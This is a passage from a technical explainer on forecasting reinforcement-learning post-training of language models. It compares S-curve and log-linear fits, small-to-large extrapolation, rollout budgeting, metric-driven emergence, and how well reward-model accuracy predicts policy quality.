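The choice of loss function also mattered. CISPO, a loss introduced by the company MiniMax, reached a substantially higher asymptote than the widely used DAPO. Both losses weight each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, because the policy has changed a little by the time the model learns from an answer. Under DAPO and GRPO, another widely used loss, a token in a good answer stops contributing to the update once this ratio passes a limit. CISPO caps the weight instead, so the model still learns from the token. *RL Scaling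 Laws for LLMs*, an overview of the field, explains that this lets the model keep learning from rare words such as "wait", which often mark a turning point in its reasoning.

DAPO's asymptote, A, was also very sensitive to the limit. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, raising the limit from 0.26 to 0.27 lowered the fitted A from 0.530 to 0.480. Such a small change seems unlikely to alter the true ceiling that much, and some of the drop may come from fitting short, unstable runs. With CISPO, changing the limit among 4, 5 and 8 made no significant difference.

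Other changes mostly saved time. PipelineRL sends each new version of the policy to the generating chips immediately, even in the middle of an answer, so fewer chips sit idle. The method of normalizing rewards made almost no difference. The paper is inconsistent about some choices. The abstract lists the order of problems and the choice of asynchronous method as mainly affecting efficiency, but the results section reports that dropping problems the policy already solves 90% of the time raised the asymptote. An appendix also lists the asynchronous method as one of the few choices that shift the asymptote. The conference slides list both choices under efficiency.

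The final recipe, ScaleRL, combines the choices that performed best. It uses PipelineRL, CISPO and the higher precision, skips problems whose 16 answers are all right or all wrong, and drops problems that have become easy. It also interrupts answers that run too long and tells the model to finish.

### Why the curves cross

A recipe with a higher ceiling may be slower to reach it, so comparing recipes after a short run can lead to the wrong choice. For example, ScaleRL had A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours with a batch size of 768, and A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours with a batch size of 2,048. The table gives the pass rates on the two fitted curves, assuming both runs started at 0.30.

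| GPU-hours | Batch of 768 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On these assumptions, the smaller batch leads until about 38,000 GPU-hours. Anyone comparing pass rates after 4,000 or 16,000 GPU-hours would choose it and end up with the worse model at 100,000. Similarly, raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens increased A from 0.610 to 0.645 but more than quadrupled C_mid.

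Fitting a curve can solve this problem by estimating A before the lines cross, but only once the slower run has begun to flatten. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the large-batch run had made about 15% of its total gain, and data from that stage would be little help in predicting where it would end.

Khatri and colleagues also reproduced four established recipes, from DeepSeek, DAPO, Magistral and MiniMax, and fitted a curve to each. ScaleRL's curve had the highest asymptote, at 0.61. With longer training, ScaleRL and the MiniMax recipe followed their curves closely. The DeepSeek recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, so there was little further training to compare with a forecast.

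The formula always rises towards A, so it cannot predict a collapse, and a developer needs some other warning that a run is about to fail. In these experiments, the best warning was the share of answers cut off by the length limit. When that share reached 10% to 15%, runs usually got worse and did not recover on their own. In ScaleRL runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, it stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

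### Taking the recipe apart again

After assembling ScaleRL, the researchers returned one component at a time to its original setting and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. They fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours, and the forecasts matched the results for the second 8,000.

This time, all the versions had asymptotes within the margin of 0.02, including the one with the DAPO loss and the one without the higher precision. In the first round, the choice of loss and the higher precision had seemed to raise the ceiling considerably. The versions now differed mostly in efficiency. When the researchers refitted the curves with the same A for every run, B was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 for the version with the DAPO loss.

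One likely reason is that the components' effects partly overlap. Higher precision helps most with losses that are sensitive to small numerical errors, and CISPO is less sensitive to them. The first-round runs were also short, and the standard recipe became unstable at around 3,500 GPU-hours, so some of the low asymptotes may have come from runs that were already becoming unstable. In either case, how much a change affects A depends on the rest of the recipe, so a gain of 0.09 on one recipe does not predict the same gain on another.

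Khatri and colleagues kept all the components anyway, reasoning that a choice that seems redundant in one setting may prevent failure in another. They had some evidence for this, since the higher precision still improved results on Scout. But they did not train the rejected options to 100,000 GPU-hours, so the ranking of the options at that scale is still a forecast.

Interconnects' *How to scale RL* points out that this is a narrower use of scaling laws than in pretraining, where they help a developer choose model size and the amount of data. The RL curves help a developer who already has a model choose which recipe to run for longer. The article also notes that the study used only one main set of mathematics problems, and that many 8-billion-parameter models can solve most problems of that kind after training only to imitate worked solutions. Harder problems might give a different curve.

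Measuring compute in GPU-hours is another limitation. A faster training system does more updates per hour, so C_mid depends on the chips and software as well as the recipe, and another team using the same recipe could get a different curve.

### S-curve or straight line?

Many runs never flatten, because developers can't afford to train for that long. Some researchers therefore use a simpler formula, as Meta did for its Muse Spark model:

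R = R₀ + b log(C / C_ref)

Here C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score, and b sets the slope. Each doubling of compute adds 0.69 × b to the score, with no ceiling.

Cheng and colleagues compared the two formulas on Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 48,000 mathematics problems in one run and added 5,000 coding problems in another. They fitted both formulas to benchmark scores from the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350. Answers grew longer during training, so the extended runs used nearly twice the compute of the first 200 updates.

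The curves were often almost indistinguishable within the fitted range, but they separate quickly beyond it. The table gives the scores that the fitted constants imply for the mixed run on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The first 200 updates took very roughly 4,000 to 5,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 32% |
| 4,000 | 44% | 45% |
| 8,000 | 46% | 52% |
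| 40,000 | 47% | 67% |

The straight line predicted later scores more accurately than the S-curve in the mathematics-only run. In the mixed run, progress slowed and the S-curve was more accurate on mathematics, planning and the average of the five benchmarks, while the straight line increasingly overestimated the scores.

Adding about a tenth more problems changed which formula worked, perhaps because the mixed run was further along an S-curve, whose upper part bends more than the middle. After 200 updates, the mixed run scored 46.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1% for the mathematics-only run. Two runs are too few to check this explanation, and a developer looking only at the first 200 updates would have had little basis for choosing between the formulas.

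For the mathematics-only run, the S-curve predicted a ceiling of 36.1% on AIME 2024, just three points above the score already reached, so a developer who believed it would have had little reason to continue training.

Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. Even within the fitted range, R² was about 0.85 to 0.93 on the coding and planning benchmarks, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 on the mathematics ones. Khatri's team had avoided most of this difficulty by fitting their curves to results on held-out problems from the same collection as the training data. Cheng and colleagues used public benchmarks, so they also had to predict how well the training would carry over to other kinds of problem.

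Averaging over several benchmarks made the curves smoother. *EdgeBench* (2026) shows the same effect in agents that improve by working in an environment for hours instead of through an RL training run. An S-curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours of scores, averaged over 134 tasks, predicted the average score up to hour 12 with an error below one point for all five models tested. The fits became more accurate as the average included more tasks. But other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, so the accurate forecast is little evidence for this particular formula. A forecast can also be accurate for the average but have large errors on single tasks.

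### Why both formulas fit

Cheng and colleagues give a mathematical explanation for the similarity. In their model, a policy first picks a strategy for a problem, such as algebra or a search through all cases, and then carries it out. Assume that training has already made the second step as reliable as it will get. The only thing still changing is u, the probability of picking a strategy that works. With a very weak KL penalty, u grows at a rate proportional to

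(u(1 − u))²

One factor of u(1 − u) measures how much the policy can learn from its attempts. If nearly all succeed or nearly all fail, there is little difference between them to learn from. The other factor appears because a given change in the model's internal scores moves a probability less when that probability is close to 0 or 1.

For a run that starts at u = 0.1, this equation implies that going from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies total compute by 1.37. The multiple is 1.27 from 0.5 to 0.7, 1.57 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 4.6 from 0.9 to 0.99. In the middle of the range, equal gains take roughly equal multiples of compute, as on the straight line. Near the top, progress slows sharply, as on the S-curve.

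The researchers prove that both formulas stay close to the true curve over a limited range. The possible error shrinks with the square of the range's width, so halving the range cuts it to about a quarter. In one example, as u rises from 0.65 to 0.95 on the training problem, the score on a closely related test problem stays within 4.9 percentage points of the best S-curve and within 1.75 points of the best straight line. In most of the other examples, the S-curve has the smaller error bound.

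The proof assumes that there is only one training problem, that all the strategies that work for it start out equally likely, and that the same strategies help on the test problems. Real training uses thousands of problems and also improves how well the model carries out each strategy. The result may explain why simple curves can fit so well, but it doesn't show that either curve is the true law.

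It does undermine one common argument for these forecasts. If both formulas are good local approximations, both will fit the early part of a run closely whatever happens later, so a high R² is very little evidence about the rest of the run. The fitted A is also just a constant that makes the S-curve match over the measured range. In the model, u eventually comes close to 1 even if the S-curve fitted to the middle of the run levels off at a different value.

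This conflicts with Khatri and colleagues' use of A as the ceiling on a recipe's performance. Their interpretation is more convincing for the largest run, which had almost stopped improving by the end, than for runs of 4,000 GPU-hours. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* cautiously estimates asymptotes only for its smallest models, with 20 million parameters, because no other runs came close to levelling off. Estimating them for its larger models would have taken about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute per run.

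### How far ahead have the forecasts gone?

The published tests extrapolate only a short way. The 8-billion-parameter runs went to twice the fitted compute, Scout's to 2.8 times, and the Qwen runs to a little under twice. In pretraining, by contrast, one of the fits behind Chinchilla used runs with at most 1/190 of the final compute. Nobody seems to have successfully predicted the result of a reinforcement learning run at 100,000 GPU-hours from its first 5,000, which would save far more money.

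The earlier examples suggest why such a forecast would be hard. For the mixed Qwen run, the S-curve and the straight line differ by six points on AIME 2024 at twice the compute and by about 20 at ten times. A test at twice the compute can sometimes show which formula predicts better, but it can't show that the better one will still be accurate at ten or twenty times.

Some researchers extrapolate the model's weights instead of its score. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), later updates mostly strengthen changes that began early. Extending those changes in a straight line produced models that performed as well as trained ones or better, with less compute. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) keeps only the most important direction of change. Its method, RELEX, estimates how quickly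 the weights move in that direction during early training and extends the movement to later steps. The resulting models matched the performance of fully trained ones.

Unlike forecasting a score, this approach produces a model that the developer can test immediately. If the extrapolated model does badly, the developer finds out before paying for the longer run.

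## Can RL on small models and budgets guide larger ones?

Small RL experiments can guide larger ones, but they are more useful for deciding how to allocate a larger budget than for predicting the resulting score. Khatri's team predicted a model's later performance from the early part of the same training run. A developer extrapolating from a small model to a large one has no early results from the large model to use.

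### Games and simulated robots

Researchers first tried using small RL runs to guide larger ones with agents that play games or control simulated robots. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) point out in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* that game scores often don't rise smoothly. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent earns one point for each enemy it shoots and ten for finishing the level. It has to learn to aim and dodge before it averages 5 or 10 points, but it needs little more skill to reach 15 or 20.

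They therefore replaced the score with the least compute that any model in the same family needs to reach it, and called this intrinsic performance, I. It followed a power law in the number of parameters N and the number of interactions with the game E:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

The formula implies that the best model size grows as a power of compute. The exponent was between 0.40 and 0.65 for three simple games and about 0.76 for a one-on-one version of Dota 2, so ten times the compute calls for a model 2.5 to 5.8 times as large, depending on the game. Hilton and colleagues consider these exponents uncertain, partly because they took measurements partway through long runs, as Kaplan's team did in pretraining. Intrinsic performance can't forecast a score, because it is itself defined in terms of compute.

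Two-player games have a smoother measure, the Elo rating. The gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found that the strength of AlphaZero agents followed power laws in parameters and compute, with nearly the same exponents in Connect Four and Pentago.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) adapted these ratings to single-player games. Two agents play the same levels, the one with the higher score on a level wins it, and a Bradley-Terry model converts the wins into ratings. The researchers fitted their laws to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOPs (floating-point arithmetic operations) and tested them on runs with 10 and 100 times the compute of the largest one.

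| Prediction | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Best model size, 10× compute | 31% too large | 3% too large |
| Elo points lost by using that size | 8 | 25 |
| Elo at 10× compute, predicted and measured | 1,152 and 1,111 | 2,043 and 2,088 |
| Elo at 100× compute, predicted and measured | 1,393 and 1,312 | 2,267 and 2,186 |

The choice of model size held up well, and even the 31% error barely affected performance. The Elo rating forecasts were less accurate and came out about 80 points too high for both games at 100 times the compute. In Craftax, a game of fighting and exploring dungeons, the last tenfold increase in compute raised the rating by 123 points, while the fitted line rises by 224. The trend may have been flattening, although the largest runs used only one model size, which may not have been the best. Straight-line fits to the average game score extrapolated much worse than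 the Elo fits.

Very small experiments in Craftax would have been misleading, because the larger of two models was ahead at 10^14 FLOPs, behind at 3 × 10^14 and ahead again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents were giving up fighting in order to enter the dungeon. Swapping one skill for another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller model could pull ahead because it gets more practice for the same compute.

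Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, kept the model size fixed and asked how to divide a budget between data and compute. Value-based methods learn to estimate the future reward of each action, and they can train on old data many times. If σ is the number of updates per new data point, the data needed to reach a given score is

D(σ) = D_min + (b/σ)^a

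where D_min, a and b are fitted constants. In an invented example with a = 0.5 and D_min = 100,000, an agent that needs 500,000 data points at σ = 1 needs only 300,000 at σ = 4, but the number of updates rises from 500,000 to 1.2 million. Rybkin and colleagues fitted such curves at low budgets and used them to predict the data and compute needed at higher ones, as well as the best σ. This helps most when data are expensive, as with a real robot.

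### Predicting a 72-billion-parameter model

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied language models across a wide range of sizes. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, repeating each configuration three times. Their outcome L is the share of 500 held-out problems that the model gets wrong, and they fitted

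log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), where k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

C is the training compute. The slope k determines how quickly the error falls, and E sets its level. K is the slope that very large models would approach, and N₀ is the model size at which the slope reaches half of K. The formula also works with the number of training problems in place of compute.

For the base models, which had no earlier post-training, the fit to sizes up to 32 billion parameters gave K = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion. The table shows what these constants imply.

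| Parameters | Slope k | Error removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.004 | 1% |
| 7B | 0.044 | 10% |
| 32B | 0.098 | 20% |
| 72B | 0.122 | 25% |
| Unlimited | 0.152 | 30% |

The fit left out the largest model, so its slope for 72 billion parameters was a prediction, and a fairly good one. A separate fit to the early part of training, which included that model, gives a slope of 0.114 at that size. For the instruction-tuned models, both fits give 0.103.

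Tan and colleagues give no formula for E, which sets the level of the curve, and without it a slope can't be turned into a score. In an appendix they try a more detailed formula with an S-shaped learning curve, but they set two of its constants using the 72-billion-parameter model's results. They therefore predicted how fast their largest model would improve, but they don't show that small models alone could have predicted its final score.

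Early versions of the study stopped at 14 billion parameters, the range that *Learning from Less* (Bauer, Walshe and colleagues, 2026) still cites. In the later fit, which includes larger models, the slope grows by 55% between 7 and 14 billion parameters but by only about 20% between 36 and 72 billion. Extending the early trend in a straight line would have overestimated the largest model.

Early rankings could also mislead. At equal compute, larger models led from the start among the smaller sizes, but the 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of the 72-billion one because a smaller model gets more updates. By the end of training, the 72-billion base model had the lower error, 0.44 against 0.49.

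The formula has no ceiling, so it implies that the error eventually falls to zero. But halving the error would take about 290 times the compute for the 72-billion-parameter model and about 8 million times for the 7-billion one. Over runs of ordinary length, the formula can fit well even if the true curve levels off, like the sigmoid that Khatri's team used.

### Repeated problems and other subjects

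A larger run needs more training examples, and good problems with known answers are scarce. Tan and colleagues tested whether repeating problems could replace adding new ones. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on the same total number of examples, drawn from problem sets of different sizes. Going through a smaller set up to 25 times did no significant harm, but 100 passes caused clear overfitting. With about 50,000 examples in total, 25 passes correspond to roughly 2,000 different problems.

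The safe number of passes may differ for other models, since the test covered only one size. It may also depend on which problems the developer keeps. Bauer and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on sets of 100 to 500 puzzles and found that a mixture of difficulties could be worth up to five times as many easy examples. A forecast therefore needs to account for the difficulty of the problems as well as their number.

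Tan's models improved on other mathematics tests, from school problems to competition ones, but barely changed on programming and science. Some of the larger models got worse on logic puzzles, most clearly those with 14 billion parameters. A curve fitted to mathematics scores would therefore not predict even the same model's scores in programming, science or logic.

### From pretraining loss to the score after RL

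Knowing how pretraining affects the gains from RL would help a developer choose which model to train. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studies this with chess, where experiments take little compute and a program can check every move. The researchers pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if all its moves in a puzzle were right. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained four of those sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million) with RL in 36 runs.

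Most of these runs ended long before they levelled off, so the researchers fitted a straight line in log compute to each one. They then related the height and slope of the lines to pretraining:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

N is the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the RL compute in FLOPs. The function f gives the score at 10^20 FLOPs, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The fitted f is about 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 × loss). At 10^20 FLOPs, a model should therefore solve 14% of the puzzles if its pretraining loss is 0.55 and 24% if it is 0.50.

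At a fixed amount of RL compute, models with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher. The rank correlation was 0.93 at 10^16 FLOPs and 0.99 at 10^20, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. Much of this ordering existed before RL began, when the rank correlation was already 0.92. The smallest models probably never used 10^20 FLOPs of RL compute, in which case their scores at that level are extrapolated.

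The slope was harder to predict. Models pretrained on more tokens improved faster. Each tenfold increase in pretraining tokens added about 1.7 percentage points to the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute. Larger models also improved somewhat faster, but the estimate of this effect varied from 0.4 to 1.4 points depending on which model size the researchers left out of the fit. These figures come from puzzles of intermediate difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the strongest models had little room to improve, so their slopes were flatter.

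To test the law on unseen sizes, the researchers removed all the runs of one size, refitted everything and predicted the missing runs.

| Size left out | Typical error in the predicted score |
|---|---|
| 20M | 1.3 points |
| 50M | 1.6 points |
| 200M | 1.7 points |
| 680M | 4.8 points |

Only the last row extrapolates to a larger model, and its error is about three times as large as the others. That model has 680 million parameters, only 3.4 times the next size down. The researchers also trained models at two sizes left out of the fit but within its range, 32 million and 410 million parameters. The typical error for these was 2.3 points, mostly because the law underpredicted the larger model's scores by 2 to 3 points.

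The researchers also used the law to divide a total budget between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to 28% for the 680-million-parameter model. These percentages are rough because the predicted score changes little near the best split, but the upward trend held across all nearly optimal splits.

A smaller experiment tried the same approach on text. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model mainly on mathematical text, saved 14 versions of it between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and applied RL to each. Versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher, and those pretrained on more tokens improved faster. This supports using pretraining loss to choose among versions of one model, but the experiment used only one model size, so it can't show whether the law would hold for a larger one.

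### Dividing a budget of rollouts

Even a developer who can't forecast the final score has to decide how to spend the budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips to study this decision, with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measure compute as the total number of rollouts:

C = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × updates

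More rollouts per problem give a less noisy estimate of which answers to reinforce, but allow fewer updates within the same budget. The table shows some ways to divide 4,194,304 rollouts, with 32 problems per batch from a set of 6,000.

| Rollouts per problem | Updates | Passes over the problems |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16,384 | 87 |
| 64 | 2,048 | 11 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 5.5 |
| 512 | 256 | 1.4 |

The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. In the main experiments, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 32 problems per batch, the best number levelled off at 512 on easy problems, where 2,048 rollouts brought no further improvement. On hard problems it levelled off earlier, and runs with 512 rollouts ended with lower scores.

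Suppose a developer runs two pilots with 32 problems per batch. The best setting is 32 rollouts per problem with a total budget of 262,144 rollouts, and 64 per problem with a budget of 1,048,576. The best number doubles when the budget quadruples, so the trend suggests 128 rollouts per problem and 1,024 updates for a budget of 4,194,304. But the developer can't tell from the pilots whether the best number levels off at 64 on these problems, in which case 64 rollouts per problem and 2,048 updates would be the better choice.

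A mistake of this size probably matters little. On easy problems, the score varied by 9.2% across the numbers of rollouts tested and by 1.9% across different numbers of problems per batch. On hard problems, the figures were 3.1% and 2.2%. Cheng, Xie and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the number of rollouts from the fitted curve, using the smallest batch of problems that trains stably, and using the rest of the budget for updates. They also raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, since a rate that suits small batches is too slow for large ones.

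Extra rollouts helped in different ways on easy and hard problems. On easy problems, which the starting model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, they mainly made the model more likely to be right on all four of four attempts (worst@4). On hard problems, which it solved at most once in 16 attempts, they mainly made it more likely to be right at least once in four attempts (best@4). If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 8% with 8 rollouts, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256.

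Using fewer rollouts per problem can still work better on hard problems, because the model may never solve some of them and learns nothing from rollouts on those. With fewer rollouts, it gets more updates on the problems where it has begun to succeed.

Training on many problems at once also favours more rollouts per problem. In a simple theoretical model with a single problem, few rollouts and many updates work better. With many problems, an update that helps on one can hurt on another, and some easy problems were almost unsolved at the end of training. At equal compute, runs with more rollouts per problem progressed more evenly across problems.

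The curves come from the whole range of budgets, with no larger budget held back to test them. They describe how the best setting changed within that range, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters.

### Which results carried over?

The direction of an effect carried over most reliably from small runs to larger ones. The number of rollouts worth using rose with the budget for all three models that Cheng, Xie and colleagues tested, and under two other training algorithms. Tan's team found the same in 7-billion-parameter models with 4 to 32 rollouts. Rankings of models were also fairly dependable, especially between versions of one model with different amounts of pretraining. They were less dependable when the models differed in size and the budget was small, as in Craftax and in the comparison of Tan's two largest models.

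Researchers usually had to measure the constants in the formulas again. Tan and colleagues repeated their experiment on Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The same formula fitted well, but K was 0.074, compared with 0.144 for instruction-tuned Qwen models. With these constants, ten times the compute would remove 14% of the error for the largest Llama model and 21% for the largest Qwen model. A developer who used the Qwen constants for Llama would have overestimated the improvement by about 50%.

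Saturation points were particularly uncertain. The two fits to the instruction-tuned Qwen models agree on the slope at 72 billion parameters, but their estimates of N₀ are 17 billion and 28 billion. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, the best number of rollouts levelled off at 512 with a training set of 6,000 problems and at 256 with 500 problems. For the other two models on easy problems, scores on held-out problems had already stopped improving or begun to fall at 128 rollouts.

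A short run on the large model can supply some of the missing numbers. The S-shaped formula in the appendix to Tan's study includes the number of training examples at which a model has made half its gain. This number varied between about 3,600 and 5,900 for models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and showed no clear trend with model size, so the researchers could not have predicted it for the largest model from the smaller ones. But when they fitted the formula to the first 30% of each model's own training, it closely matched the rest.

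## Which outcome should be measured?

The same training runs can look steady, abrupt, saturated or harmful, depending on which outcome a researcher plots. Average accuracy on problems like those used in training is usually the easiest to forecast. Success on whole tasks, performance on unfamiliar problems and safe behaviour often matter more to users, but researchers forecast them less often and less accurately.

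### How one run can give several curves

Suppose a task takes ten steps, one wrong step ruins it, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p then completes the task with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per step | Average wrong steps per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Here, a 9-point rise in accuracy per step raises the completion rate by 55 points. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per step would complete only 0.1% of tasks. On a plot of the completion rate, steady improvement in accuracy per step from 0.50 to 0.99 would therefore look like a long period of no progress followed by a sudden jump.

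Allowing many attempts changes the curve in a different way. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 does. For a problem with success rate p, pass@64 is 1 − (1 − p)^64. If training raises p from 1% to 2%, pass@1 gains one point and pass@64 rises from 47% to 73%. Raising p from 10% to 20% adds ten points to pass@1 but almost nothing to pass@64, which was already 99.9%.

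Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time before training, and afterwards always solves one and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 30% to 50%, while its pass@64 falls from almost 100% to 50%. This helps a developer who shows users a single answer, but hurts one who samples many answers and can reliably pick the best. *IsoCompute Playbook* found that extra rollouts mainly improved worst@4 on easy problems and best@4 on hard ones, so either measure alone would have missed part of the improvement.

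### Is emergence an effect of the metric?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By this definition, nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come mainly from the choice of metric. They assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The chance of producing the right token is e^(−loss), so the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly

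accuracy ≈ e^(−L × loss)

With ten tokens, losses of 0.105, 0.051 and 0.010 give accuracies of 35%, 60% and 90%, as in the table. The expected number of wrong tokens, L × (1 − e^(−loss)), falls much more evenly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" compared two ways of scoring arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When only a completely correct answer counted, the ability to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. Scoring the same answers by the number of wrong digits showed smooth improvement.

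Small test sets can exaggerate the jump. A model with an accuracy of 0.50 per step has a true completion rate of 0.1% on ten-step tasks, but it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a hundred of them. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions and found that all the GPT-3 models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple choice.

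But sometimes the all-or-nothing result is what matters. If an agent gets nine of the ten steps in a bank transfer right, the money may still not arrive. A developer can forecast the accuracy per step and convert it to a completion rate, but the conversion magnifies any error in the forecast. If the forecast is 95% and is accurate to within one percentage point, the completion rate is between 54% and 66% for ten steps, and between 0.2% and 1.7% for a hundred steps, an eightfold range. The conversion also assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real models.

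Quanta Magazine reported that other researchers doubt the metric fully explains emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" under other metrics. It also calls the threshold for emergence in the BIG-Bench analysis notably stringent, and such a threshold would make emergence look rarer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuous behaviour even with continuous measures. Wang's team may have seen another case when the training loss of their 72-billion-parameter reward model suddenly dropped. A continuous metric removes one common cause of jumps, but the curve may still not be smooth.

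### What each outcome can miss

Post-training studies have fitted or plotted at least seven kinds of outcome.

| Outcome | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Preference loss | Continuous and cheap to measure | Whether the policy's answers get better |
| Ranking accuracy | Easy to compare between reward models | The gaps between scores, and errors on answers unlike the test pairs |
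| Proxy reward | Available throughout training | Overoptimization |
| Gold reward | Can reveal overoptimization | Differences between the gold model and people |
| Win rate judged by a model | Compares whole answers | The judge's biases, such as a preference for length |
| Held-out pass rate | A rule can check it, on problems like the training ones | Faulty reasoning, and performance on other tasks |
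| Outside benchmarks | Closer to the intended use | Small gains hidden by noise, and abilities the benchmark doesn't cover |

A win rate also has a ceiling, so continuing progress can look like saturation. Moving from 50% to 55% against a fixed opponent corresponds to 35 Elo points, while moving from 90% to 95% corresponds to 130. A developer can partly avoid this by converting win rates to Elo before fitting a curve, or by choosing a stronger opponent.

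### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Across a wide range of reward models, the more accurate ones usually give better policies, but the relationship is loose and can disappear when only good reward models are compared.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the researchers compared the proxy's accuracy with the fraction of the possible improvement that the policy achieved:

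(gold reward after optimizing the proxy − starting gold reward) / (gold reward after optimizing the gold model − starting gold reward)

The rank correlation between a proxy reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different policies. Testing accuracy on the subject of interest didn't always help. For mathematics, the correlation was 0.61 under best-of-n but only 0.15 under PPO.

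If a reward model's errors were purely random, accuracy would be enough to predict how much of a gain in proxy reward carries over to the gold reward. Wen and colleagues calculate this relationship numerically for normally distributed rewards and noise. It can also be written as

share carried over = sin²(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

where accuracy is measured on random pairs of answers. A reward model with 75% accuracy would pass on half of the gain, and one with 90% accuracy would pass on about 90%. The measured results included clear exceptions. With one gold model, best-of-n caused almost no fall in gold reward for any proxy, while with another the gold reward fell for nearly all of them. Since the researchers created the differences between reward models by flipping labels at random, the systematic errors of ordinary reward models might weaken the relationship further.

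*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. The researchers scored 113 reward models on it, then used each model to choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven other benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with these best-of-n results.

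The researchers also trained policies with PPO against 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a comparable DPO model averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO model, so a higher benchmark score within that range brought almost no benefit. They used the best checkpoint from each run, which may have hidden differences in how soon the policies began to overoptimize.

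Some reward models with high scores trained much worse policies because they had been built from a different starting model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model instead of using the published reward model directly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE test, found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and RLHF results among top reward models. When all the scores are high and close together, other properties can easily determine which policy comes out best, so this correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

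One such property is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers. It doesn't affect best-of-n, which depends only on how the answers are ranked, but Razin and colleagues showed that low variance slows reinforcement learning.

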